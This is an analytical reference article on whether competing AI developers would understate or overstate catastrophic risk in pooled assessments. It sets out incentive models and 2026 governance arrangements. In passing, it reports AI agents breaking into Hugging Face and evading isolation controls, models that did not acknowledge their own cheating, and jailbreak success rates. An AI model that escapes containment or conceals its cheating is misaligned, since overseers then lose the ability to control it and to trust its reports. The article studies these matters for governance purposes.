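# Whether competing AI developers would understate or overstate catastrophic risk in pooled assessments

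## What is a pooled risk assessment, and what could a developer misreport in it?

A pooled risk assessment combines several AI developers' reports of danger into a single judgement, which the group then uses to decide whether a release or a training run goes ahead. It covers large dangers, such as help with biological weapons, powerful cyberattacks, or AI systems that act outside human control. Much of the evidence about these dangers is held by a few companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, which build highly capable models and compete to sell them. A good estimate therefore depends on firms that have a financial interest in the result. A developer might have reason to report less risk than it believes exists, because a high estimate can delay its own product. It might also have reason to report more, because a high estimate can stop a leading rival or bring in rules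 that smaller firms cannot afford to meet.

### Why developers would pool their estimates

The case for pooling starts from a problem that arises even among honest people with nothing to gain. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls it the unilateralist's curse. It occurs when any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, and each member takes it if she estimates that it will do more good than harm. The step then happens whenever the most optimistic member favours it, whatever the others think.

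Suppose five developers can each release a system of about the same power, and they agree that nobody should release if the chance of catastrophe is 2.5% or more. The true chance is 3%, and their honest estimates are 1.5%, 2.8%, 3%, 3.2% and 4.5%. The average is exactly right, and four of the five would wait. But the developer with the 1.5% estimate releases, so the other four don't reduce the risk by waiting.

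Bostrom and colleagues put this into a small model. Each of N members sees the true value of the step plus a random error. If p is the chance that one member mistakes a harmful step for a good one, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the errors follow a bell curve and the step is harmful by one standard deviation of those errors, a single member gets it wrong 16% of the time, but with five members who can each act alone, the step goes ahead 58% of the time. For a step half as harmful, the figure is 84%. The model assumes that no member is selfish and that their estimates are unbiased. On the same assumptions, acting on the average of the five estimates would cut the 58% to about 1%, and a majority vote would cut it to about 3%.

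A fully rational member would correct for the curse without talking to anyone. Her choice matters only when nobody else has acted, which means that all the others judged the step harmful, so she has reason to distrust her own favourable estimate. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, an online essay on the game theory, shows that this correction keeps a mistake from becoming inevitable as the group grows. The error rate can still be high, however, whereas a majority vote drives it quickly towards zero. The essay also cites a study of federal auctions in which firms made the matching correction to their bids rather well. But a developer facing an irreversible release may get only one try, unlike bidders in such auctions, who get many.

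*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes that the curse does much harm. It cites a concession by Bostrom and colleagues, who thought it unclear whether a rule against acting alone would have improved history. Under such a rule, for example, Daniel Ellsberg might have had to keep the Pentagon Papers to himself. This objection is weaker when a mistake is permanent. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but once it publishes an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, no later vote can undo the release.

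### The steps of a pooled assessment

Pooling takes the decision away from the most optimistic developer and gives it to the group. It would work roughly as follows.

1. Each developer gathers private evidence, such as test results, records of misuse, incidents during training and the judgement of its own staff.
2. It sends the group a report. This may be a probability, a rating on a scale, or a finding that a model has or lacks some dangerous ability.
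3. The group applies a combination rule, for instance an average or a vote, to turn the reports into one estimate.
4. It compares that estimate with the group threshold, the level of pooled risk at or above which it delays.
5. The release or training run waits or goes ahead.

The five estimates above average 3%, which exceeds the group threshold of 2.5%, so every developer waits. If the developer that believes 4.5% reports 1.5% instead, the average falls to 2.4%, and this one false report allows a release that pooling the honest estimates would have prevented.

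Developers could share their evidence along with the number, and Bostrom and colleagues treat sharing data and reasoning as the first safeguard. They also explain that it may not be enough, because the details can be dangerous to spread and people often still disagree after a full briefing. Competing companies also have trade secrets to protect. The group may then receive only the number, which is close to what economists call cheap talk, a statement that the speaker gives up nothing to make and the listener cannot check.

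A badly chosen rule for combining reports can bring back the original problem in reverse, with the same mathematics but the opposite sign. If any single high report is enough to force a delay, the most pessimistic member decides for everyone, and the group forgoes too many good steps. The result also depends on whose reports count. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations voting on a geoengineering project when one of them intends to press ahead regardless, and they doubt whether the other four should count its vote. The same doubt would apply to a developer that reports on other companies' models but will not accept a delay to its own.

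### Misreporting and being wrong

A developer understates risk when it reports a lower risk than it privately believes, and overstates risk when it reports a higher one. Both definitions compare the report with the developer's belief, so a developer that reports its belief accurately does neither, even if that belief is badly wrong.

Suppose a model carries a 3% risk and its developer reports 1.5%. If the company's tests indicated 3% and its leaders believed them but wrote down 1.5%, the company has understated the risk. If the tests missed the dangerous behaviour, it has made an honest mistake. A third possibility is wishful thinking, where staff with a launch date ahead of them and shares in the company read ambiguous results as favourably as possible and come to believe 1.5%. Self-interest lowered their estimate, but they reported what they believed, so this does not count as understating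 here.

The group receives the same 1.5% whether the developer is lying or sincerely optimistic, and waiting to see what happens will rarely settle which it was, because a model with a 3% risk of catastrophe causes none 97 times in 100. The difference matters mainly for the remedy. A penalty for lying may deter a developer that knows the risk is higher than it reports, but it does nothing about sincere optimism, which calls for a second assessment by people with no stake in the launch. A developer that skips a test because it would have to report the result falls between these two cases. Its report matches its belief, so a rule that forbids only false statements will not catch it.

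### What a report is about, and what it can delay

The reports discussed so far concern one shared risk. In practice, a developer could report on its own model, a rival's model, or the technology as a whole, and its incentives differ for each.

A developer knows far more about its own model than anyone else does, and reporting a high risk for that model delays its own sales. It knows less about a rival's model. It can test whatever the rival has released, and can examine an open-weight model in detail, but it normally cannot see the rival's unreleased systems or the safeguards around them. If it exaggerates the risk, the immediate harm falls on the rival. A report on the technology as a whole might estimate the chance that systems able to improve themselves will escape control. Every developer has some evidence on that, but nobody can easily check the answer, and the consequences affect the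 whole industry, though not evenly. The same company could therefore understate some risks and overstate others at the same time.

The kind of delay matters as much. A targeted hold stops one developer's model while other developers continue. In June 2026, for example, the US government used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models temporarily out of public access. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, called the step unprecedented. No pool of developers took part in that decision.

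An industry-wide pause binds every developer in the pool at once. Bostrom and colleagues describe a precedent from biology. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. The slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 would also apply across companies.

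A report on a single model leads most naturally to a targeted hold, and a report on the technology to a pause, but either can have the other effect. If one developer finds a danger in a training method that everybody uses, a report on its own model could stop the whole industry. A rule that halts all training above some level of capability is formally a pause, but if only one company has reached that level, it works as a hold on that company.

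### How close practice is in late 2026

No body yet pools developers' risk estimates to reach a binding decision. Several existing or planned arrangements supply parts of the process.

Developers already share evidence through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. In congressional testimony in June, its director, Meserole (2026), named Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members. The members signed a sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, it covers weaknesses in models, such as "jailbreaks" that get around safeguards; threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access; and "capabilities of concern", such as skills useful for making weapons or mounting cyberattacks. The forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 the firms had exchanged jailbreak collections and safety protocols,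 under arrangements designed to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. The forum also planned a trial with AI companies outside its membership. A May 2026 brief described the purpose as pooling knowledge on specific risks (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). The forum describes members pooling evidence, but no step at which they submit a probability of catastrophe, combine their figures or accept a delay.

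An earlier proposal dealt more directly with reporting. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggested that developers send their risk assessments to governments, independent experts and one another, and that only developers who contribute should receive other developers' information. Recipients would still decide for themselves how to respond. The reciprocity rule gives a company a reason to join but not, on its own, a reason to report accurately.

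Outside evaluators could help there by checking the private evidence before it goes into a report. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei committed Anthropic in September 2026 to giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would follow, though each commitment covered access only to the company making it.

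The White House accord of 29 September 2026, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, also works company by company. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a self-regulatory plan built on internal controls and independent audits. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, likewise call the commitments voluntary. Deadlines followed in December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, minimum internal standards for those controls are due and the companies aim to have an independent board committee review compliance, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

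The US government is also collecting information. The task force behind the accord held its first official meeting in mid-October, which started a 120-day window for settling the government's approach. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force plans a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, and is commissioning a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. The meeting did not cover new rules. A separate government framework, which is voluntary and unpublished, reportedly includes a 30-day review of the models that companies submit. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), a company's own staff would have limited access to the model during that review. That is a form of delay, but the government assesses the models itself, one at a time.

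Future pooled assessments would most likely take place under the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch by early 2027 without government oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported the plan. The body would be modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors, but Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that its enforcement powers remain undefined. It is also undecided whether the body would run tests itself. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the planners expect to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round of assessments, though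 their models could come under the standards later if they became capable enough.

Some companies outside the planning group already suspect its motives. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but questions who should draft them, which companies should have a say and "whose interests the rules are protecting" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

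## When does a developer gain by shading its report, and in which direction?

A developer gains by misreporting only if the false report moves the group to a decision it prefers. What it prefers depends partly on the danger and partly on money. The small model below combines these motives. It is an illustration made for this reference, with invented figures, and it uses four quantities:

- *p* is the developer's own estimate of the catastrophe risk that the delay would remove.
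- *H* is the loss that the developer would itself bear in a catastrophe.
- *L* is the profit it loses by being delayed.
- *R* is the profit it gains from the delay's effect on its rivals, which is negative if they benefit.

The developer wants the delay when pH + R > L, or equivalently when p > (L − R)/H. The right-hand side of the second inequality is its private threshold, the risk above which it would choose to wait.

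Suppose for now that this developer's report decides whether the pooled estimate reaches the group threshold. If the developer's private threshold is higher than the group's, it understates when its estimate falls between the two, because an honest report would cause a delay it doesn't want. If its private threshold is lower, it overstates when its estimate falls between them, because an honest report would allow something it would rather stop. At any other estimate, an honest report leads to the outcome it prefers.

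Let H be 100, so that L and R are percentages of what the developer would lose in a catastrophe, and let the group threshold be 5%. A developer then has reason to understate the risk if the net commercial cost of the delay, L − R, is more than 5, and reason to overstate it if the net cost is less than 5. A developer can have reason to overstate even if it has no wish to hurt a rival. For example, a developer with L = 2 and R = 0 has a private threshold of 2%, so it would exaggerate a 3% risk because it finds the group's 5% threshold too lax.

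### The same developers under two kinds of delay

Suppose a leader has the most capable models and a laggard still hopes to catch up. Under a targeted hold on its new model, the leader loses 12, including the customers who leave for competitors, so its private threshold is 12%. The laggard loses nothing and gains 3 by picking up some of those customers. Its private threshold is −3%, so it would want the hold even if it thought the model perfectly safe.

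If an industry-wide pause replaces the hold and fixes the order of the race, both companies lose 4 in postponed income. The leader also gains 3 because nobody can overtake it during the pause, and the laggard loses another 3 for the same reason.

| Delay | Developer | L | R | Private threshold (H = 100) | When a false report pays | Private threshold (H = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted hold on the leader | Leader | 12 | 0 | 12% | Understates a risk from 5% up to 12% | 1.2% |
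| Targeted hold on the leader | Laggard | 0 | 3 | −3% | Overstates any risk below 5% | −0.3% |
| Industry-wide pause | Leader | 4 | 3 | 1% | Overstates a risk between 1% and 5% | 0.1% |
| Industry-wide pause | Laggard | 4 | −3 | 7% | Understates a risk from 5% up to 7% | 0.7% |

Suppose both companies believe the risk is 6%. The leader understates it if the group is considering a hold, and the laggard understates it if the group is considering a pause. In each case the other company tells the truth. If both believe the risk is 3%, the laggard exaggerates it to get a hold and the leader exaggerates it to get a pause. Even when beliefs about the risk are fixed, a company's place in the race does not predict its bias unless one also knows whether the group is considering a hold or a pause.

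The swap depends on the pause really fixing the order, which a cap on capability that binds only the leader would not do.

Honest estimates could easily fall within these ranges. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the answers of AI models with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The researchers' median was 5%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. But they were estimating total existential risk, which is presumably more than any single delay would remove.

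The kind of delay also matters in other models. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. It calculates how harmful a loss of control must be before each state prefers to pause, with separate thresholds for when the rival also pauses and when it keeps going. Under some conditions the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, which fits the laggard's greater reluctance in the table. But this frontrunner is willing to pause alone because it is likely to win anyway, whereas the leader in the example loses customers at once.

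*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies a "hurdle" that is close to the private threshold. The hurdle is the reduction in hazard that makes a lab accept one more month of delay. In the model, three racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common limit on the share of computing power used for research would extend that period to 69 months.

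At the racing pace, a lab accepts another month only if it lowers cumulative hazard, the monthly risks added up, by 0.083. Just 0.0075 of that comes from impatience for profits and from each lab counting only its own share of the hazard. The contest to arrive first accounts for the rest, and a common rule removes that contest because all the labs arrive together. Gan's figures thus suggest that competition can raise a private threshold about elevenfold. The elevenfold figure is not a measurement, because Gan assumed that racing labs put half of their computing power into research, then set the strength of the contest so that the model would produce that share.

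A stricter group threshold also shifts misreporting toward understatement. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that outside assessors estimate each company's risk and that the government cap their weighted average, for example at 1% existential risk a month. If the group threshold in the table were 1%, the leader would no longer have reason to overstate under a pause, and the laggard would understate any risk from 1% up to 7%.

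The AI Futures Project expects companies to press the assessors to find their systems safe. It also notes that a limit on computing power would apply to all leading companies equally, whereas a government could use company-by-company risk judgements to punish a company it disliked. By the formula, that company's rivals would have a reason to help.

### When other reports count too

Assuming that one report settles the matter makes developers look more honest than they would be. Li, Rosen and Suen's *Conflicts and Common Interests in Committees*, the closest formal precursor to this model, studies two people who must accept or reject a proposal. Each has private evidence, and they differ in how much they mind wrongly accepting compared with wrongly rejecting, so they have different standards for accepting. Evidence that falls between those standards is in a "disagreement zone", where one person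 would accept and the other would reject. When the evidence is strong enough either way, they agree.

But neither member knows what the other has seen, so neither can tell whether their combined evidence will fall in the zone. Li and colleagues show that if the members' preferences differ at all, they won't both report truthfully under any fixed rule that responds to every small change in the reports. In their example of a hiring committee, a member who favours candidates from her own field exaggerates their merits, partly because she expects her colleagues to understate them.

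A leader facing a hold would reason the same way. Even if it believes the risk is only 3%, the other reports might push the average past 5%, so it has reason to submit 1% to make that less likely. Developers are therefore tempted to shade their reports even outside the ranges in the table. The temptation is limited, because each member also wants to learn from the others' evidence, and Li and colleagues find that committees can still make better decisions than a single member would.

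### Taking one's own ruin seriously

The results depend heavily on H. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster affects both firms only by ending their future profits. They add that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted losses to society. An executive who expects to die in the catastrophe has more to lose than a shareholder does.

The last column of the table raises H tenfold to represent this. All four private thresholds fall below 5%. The leader that would have understated an 11% risk to avoid a hold would now exaggerate a 2% risk to have its own model stopped. Under a hold, the gap between the leader's and laggard's thresholds shrinks from 15 percentage points to 1.5. If the group responded by lowering its own threshold to 1%, each range of risk in which a company gains by misreporting would be at most one percentage point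 wide. Commercial rivalry would then give the companies little reason to lie.

People who fear death may still have reason to launch early. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people now alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a safe superintelligence could extend this to about 1,400 by curing disease and ageing. If the choice is between launching at once and never launching, launching raises life expectancy as long as x, the chance that it kills everyone, is below about 97%, because (1 − x) × 1,400 is then more than 40. When waiting makes the technology safer, Bostrom finds that some delay is often worthwhile, but usually no more than a few years. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept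 bigger gambles than humanity as a whole should.

This reasoning implies a minimum private threshold. If an executive has a 1% chance of dying from other causes during the delay and hopes for a very long life after a successful launch, she gains from waiting only if it removes more than about one percentage point of risk, however highly she values her life. That adds roughly one point to every figure in the last column, so the leader's threshold for a hold becomes 2.2%. All four thresholds are still below 5%, but increasing H cannot reduce them to zero.

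### A loss that everyone shares

Executives can estimate L from sales forecasts, but they can't estimate H from the company's accounts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many harms from AI fall on third parties, while a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. A catastrophe can cost shareholders no more than the value of their shares. Deaths among strangers count toward H only to the extent that executives care about them or expect to pay for them.

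In the table, a delay removes all of the reported risk. In practice, a rival may be about to release a similar model, and a catastrophe caused by that model would hurt the developer as much as one caused by its own. If q is the share of the reported risk that the delay would remove, the private threshold becomes (L − R)/(qH). When q is a half, the leader's threshold for a hold doubles from 12% to 24%. When q is zero, the leader opposes the hold however large H is.

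Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a starker version of this result. In a two-player race where the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe hurts both equally, the harm from the catastrophe cancels out of each player's choice between deploying and waiting. Players may then deploy even when they expect to lose by it, and Tan finds that they do so under a wider range of conditions as the catastrophe gets worse. Similarly, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that competing firms in their model race towards artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) above a critical market size, even though reaching it has negative expected value for them.

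Tan's cancellation requires a rival that will carry on regardless, so it does not apply to a pause that also binds the rival. Suppose H is 1,000, a hold on the leader would remove only a twentieth of the risk, and a pause would remove all of it. The leader's private threshold is then 24% for the hold and 0.1% for the pause. The same frightened company would understate the danger of its own model to avoid a hold and overstate the danger of the technology to encourage a pause. Raising H makes a developer more willing to accept restraint only where it expects restraint to work.

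A developer that thinks its rivals are more reckless may believe a hold would increase the danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes this argument about a company that pauses alone: "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower its existing protections. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

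In the formula, such a developer has a negative q, and a larger H makes it oppose the hold more strongly. With q = −0.2 and H = 1,000, a hold on a model that carries a 5% risk adds one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe. The developer counts that as a loss of 10, on top of the 12 in lost profit. It might therefore understate the risk out of conscience. The belief is also convenient, and developers cannot all be right in thinking themselves more careful than the others. A group could reveal the disagreement by asking separately how risky the model is and what a delay would achieve.

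### What a false report costs

A modest penalty stops misreporting where the developer has little to gain from it. Suppose a false report, which has carried no penalty so far, lowers the developer's expected payoff by 2 through fines, lost trust and trouble with staff. The leader facing a hold now understates the risk only when it is 10% or lower, and under a pause it overstates the risk only when it is above 3%. The laggard no longer has a reason to understate under a pause, but it still exaggerates any risk below 5% to get a hold imposed on the leader, since it gains at least 3 by doing so.

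A developer that shades its report could be penalized under California's SB 53. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to send the state regular assessments of the risk from models they use internally, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation. An analysis for the California State Assembly records that amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and exempted statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

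The top fine, $1 million, is small beside the harms the law addresses. The text of the act, in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk by incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The good-faith exemption also makes a false probability hard to punish, because a prosecutor would need evidence of what the company believed.

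The ban covers a developer's statements about its own models, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, so it would not apply to a laggard that exaggerates the danger of the leader's model. One commenter there feared that companies would respond by not discussing catastrophic risk at all. A developer in a pooled assessment could hardly stay silent, but it could give ratings too vague to prove false.

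Concern for reputation may deter the laggard from misreporting more than it deters the leader. If the laggard reports alarming test results on a model the leader has released, other companies can repeat the tests, and a company caught exaggerating would lose influence over later decisions. The leader's reports on its own unreleased models are harder for others to check.

The people who write the report may also refuse to lie. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth‐Telling*, combined data from 90 experiments in which participants could earn more by misreporting something only they knew, such as the roll of a die. People lied surprisingly little, and the evidence suggests they care about both being honest and looking honest. A company's risk report passes through researchers, managers and lawyers, any of whom might object. SB 53 strengthens their position by requiring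 anonymous channels for concerns about catastrophic risk and forbidding retaliation, although amendments removed this protection for contractors, according to the Assembly's analysis.

Unlike a die roll, which has one result, evidence about a catastrophe usually supports a range of estimates. A researcher who would refuse to invent a result might still agree to use the more favourable of two defensible methods. If a leading developer's tests are consistent with a risk anywhere from 4% to 8%, and its best estimate is 6%, it can understate the risk by enough to escape a hold by submitting 4%, without anyone on its staff signing a figure they couldn't defend.

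## What pulls developers toward understating risk?

The most direct reason to report a low risk is that reporting a high one can delay a model's release and add to its costs. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI rates its own models and does not deploy one rated "High" until safeguards have sufficiently reduced its risks. A model rated "Critical" needs such safeguards even during development. In August 2026, after early evidence that its Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity, OpenAI expanded its monitoring. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the resulting computing overhead at about 20%.

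A delay also weakens a developer's market position, because customers who need a model this quarter may build their products around a rival's and stay with it. Both losses raise a developer's private threshold. The executives responsible for sales also make the final decision on the rating. At OpenAI, the company's leaders can reject the recommendations of an internal Safety Advisory Group. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer approve each risk report. Boards oversee both companies' processes.

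### A danger that rivals share

A developer that moves faster keeps most of the gain but shares the danger with its rivals. Gan quantifies this in the model that compares 18 months of racing with 69 months under a common rule. In that model, a catastrophe at any of the three labs ends the future profits of all three, so a lab that speeds up considers only a third of the hazard it adds. Gan separates this effect from the effect of competing to be first.

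| What drives the labs | Computing power put into research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Contest for the market and shared hazard (racing) | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only: each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| Shared hazard only: speed does not help win the market | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

The 75% comes from an AI Futures Project scenario and is not an estimate of the real danger. The two forces together do far more harm than either alone, because a lab that counts a third of the hazard in effect triples the weight it gives every private gain from speed. If racing instead carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the shared hazard accounts for slightly more than half of the avoidable risk, averaged over the two orders of removing the forces.

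Even the common rule here maximises only the labs' own combined profits, and leaves out deaths and losses among everyone else.

The labs in Gan's model choose speeds and do not file reports, but the same incentives would affect a report. A racing lab that would have to wait alone would accept an extra month of delay only if it added 33 times as much safety as the common rule requires. Many delays that would benefit the group would therefore be unwelcome to the lab, which could avoid them by reporting that they would achieve very little. Even an honest report would add limited safety if it delayed only the lab that filed it. If one lab slows to the cautious pace and its rivals respond in their own interest, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement under a common rule.

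### An admission on file

A high estimate also creates a record that the developer knew of the risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), considers a company that recognises a risk, adds protections and later weakens them. The company would struggle to argue in court that any resulting harm was unforeseeable.

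In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI* (2026). In a case like that, a written risk estimate that the company had sent to its competitors a month before the attack would be useful evidence that the harm was foreseeable.

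The law also discourages understating risk. SB 53 penalises false statements, and a plaintiff has an even stronger case if a company's public figure is low while its internal one is high. A company faces less legal risk if both figures are low, and it can keep them low by never running the test that would produce a high one.

### How an estimate comes out low without a lie

The simplest way for a developer to understate risk is to test weakly. One easy way to check whether a model broke the rules of a task is to ask it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tried this and found that models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. A developer that relied on such questions would get reassuring answers without anyone falsifying results.

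A company also decides how many people look for danger and where in the organization they work. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

Even thorough testing may not narrow the range of risk estimates a developer can defend. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of its quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't establish that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic reports that it applied the stricter safeguards in such cases.

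A shorter list of threats also lowers a developer's estimate of total risk, even if the model hasn't changed, because dangers left off the list aren't counted. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in April 2025. The same revision removed an explicit category for "unknown unknowns". The essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects that this category was meant to allow for dangers nobody had yet identified, so revising the list once a new danger becomes known defeats its purpose. The estimate falls even if a company sincerely believes that a shorter list directs attention to what matters most.

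Last, a risk estimate depends on an assumption about how well safeguards work. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, puts the chance that a single jailbreak attempt extracts help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 25% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 69% chance against Neon. Real attempts are not independent, and a company might ban the user after the third. But two analysts could start from the same test result and send the group very different estimates because one assumed a single attempt and the other assumed 20.

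Williams and colleagues found that companies appear to lack rigorous methods for judging their own safeguards. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, for example, that during the Hugging Face incident its models got around controls meant to isolate them and also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure. Any risk estimate made before July that gave those controls full credit was too low, even if its author was honest.

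### Safeguards that follow a rival down

A developer can also reach a low estimate by measuring only marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. They contrast this with aviation, where a company could hardly persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

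OpenAI's clause, which dates from April 2025, applies when another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements if it has rigorously confirmed the facts and judges that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach in May, and began rewriting it in August.

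Google DeepMind dropped a broader version of the idea in September 2025, but its framework from that month still allows weaker security for a model whose abilities do not differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security.

Meta's 2025 framework counts a model as a critical risk only if a given attack would not happen without "this particular model". If two companies release equally dangerous models, an attacker could use either one, so each company can truthfully report that its model falls below the threshold. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice. They compare such reasoning to a case in which five asbestos mines each exposed the same worker, and exposure at any two would have caused his disease. Each mine's operator could say that he would have fallen ill anyway, yet some courts would hold all five liable.

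A developer has the most reason to follow a rival if the least careful developer alone determines the danger. Polborn (2025) models this case in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. Each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on a technology. Looser restrictions improve a player's chance of winning, but a catastrophe occurs if the loosest choice exceeds some unknown limit. A player that is stricter than its loosest rival makes nobody safer and is less likely to win. In equilibrium all players therefore choose the same level, and only the most reckless player's preferences determine which levels can last.

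Williams and colleagues dispute the premise that matching a rival's model adds no danger, because the risks from several models can add up. If one poorly controlled model has a 1% chance of causing a loss of control, two such models could nearly double that chance, and escaped systems might make each other more dangerous. Accidents also become more common as more people use risky models. Even for deliberate misuse, matching a rival leaves the danger unchanged only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both.

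A company must also judge the rival's abilities and safeguards from outside. Overrating the abilities or underrating the safeguards would let it relax under the clause, so a company that wants to relax has a reason to do both. It could then report too much risk for the rival's model and too little for its own.

Small increases in risk can add up even when every report is accurate. Suppose the models already on the market create a 1% risk, and each company may release a model that adds no more than half a percentage point. After six releases that each add the full half point, the total is 4%. A group that would refuse any total above 3% may never have stopped a release, because each report covered only the latest addition. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. No company has understated anything by this reference's definition, but the group needed to ask each developer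 what the total risk would be after its release.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic's policy used to contain a similar clause. From October 2024 it allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. According to GovAI, the policy also contained a firmer promise, that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability.

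Anthropic removed that promise on 24 February 2026. In its announcement, it cited test results too ambiguous to persuade others, a political climate hostile to regulation, and future requirements that a single company would struggle to meet. A RAND report that it cited described one standard of protection against theft by the most capable states as "currently not possible". The company also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many close observers concluded that Anthropic had broken its commitments.

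Anthropic acknowledged that it could have defined the safeguards for later levels so that compliance was easy, but it thought this would undermine the intended spirit of the policy. Doing so would have understated risk in a way that was hard to notice, because the promise would have remained in force but would no longer have stopped anything.

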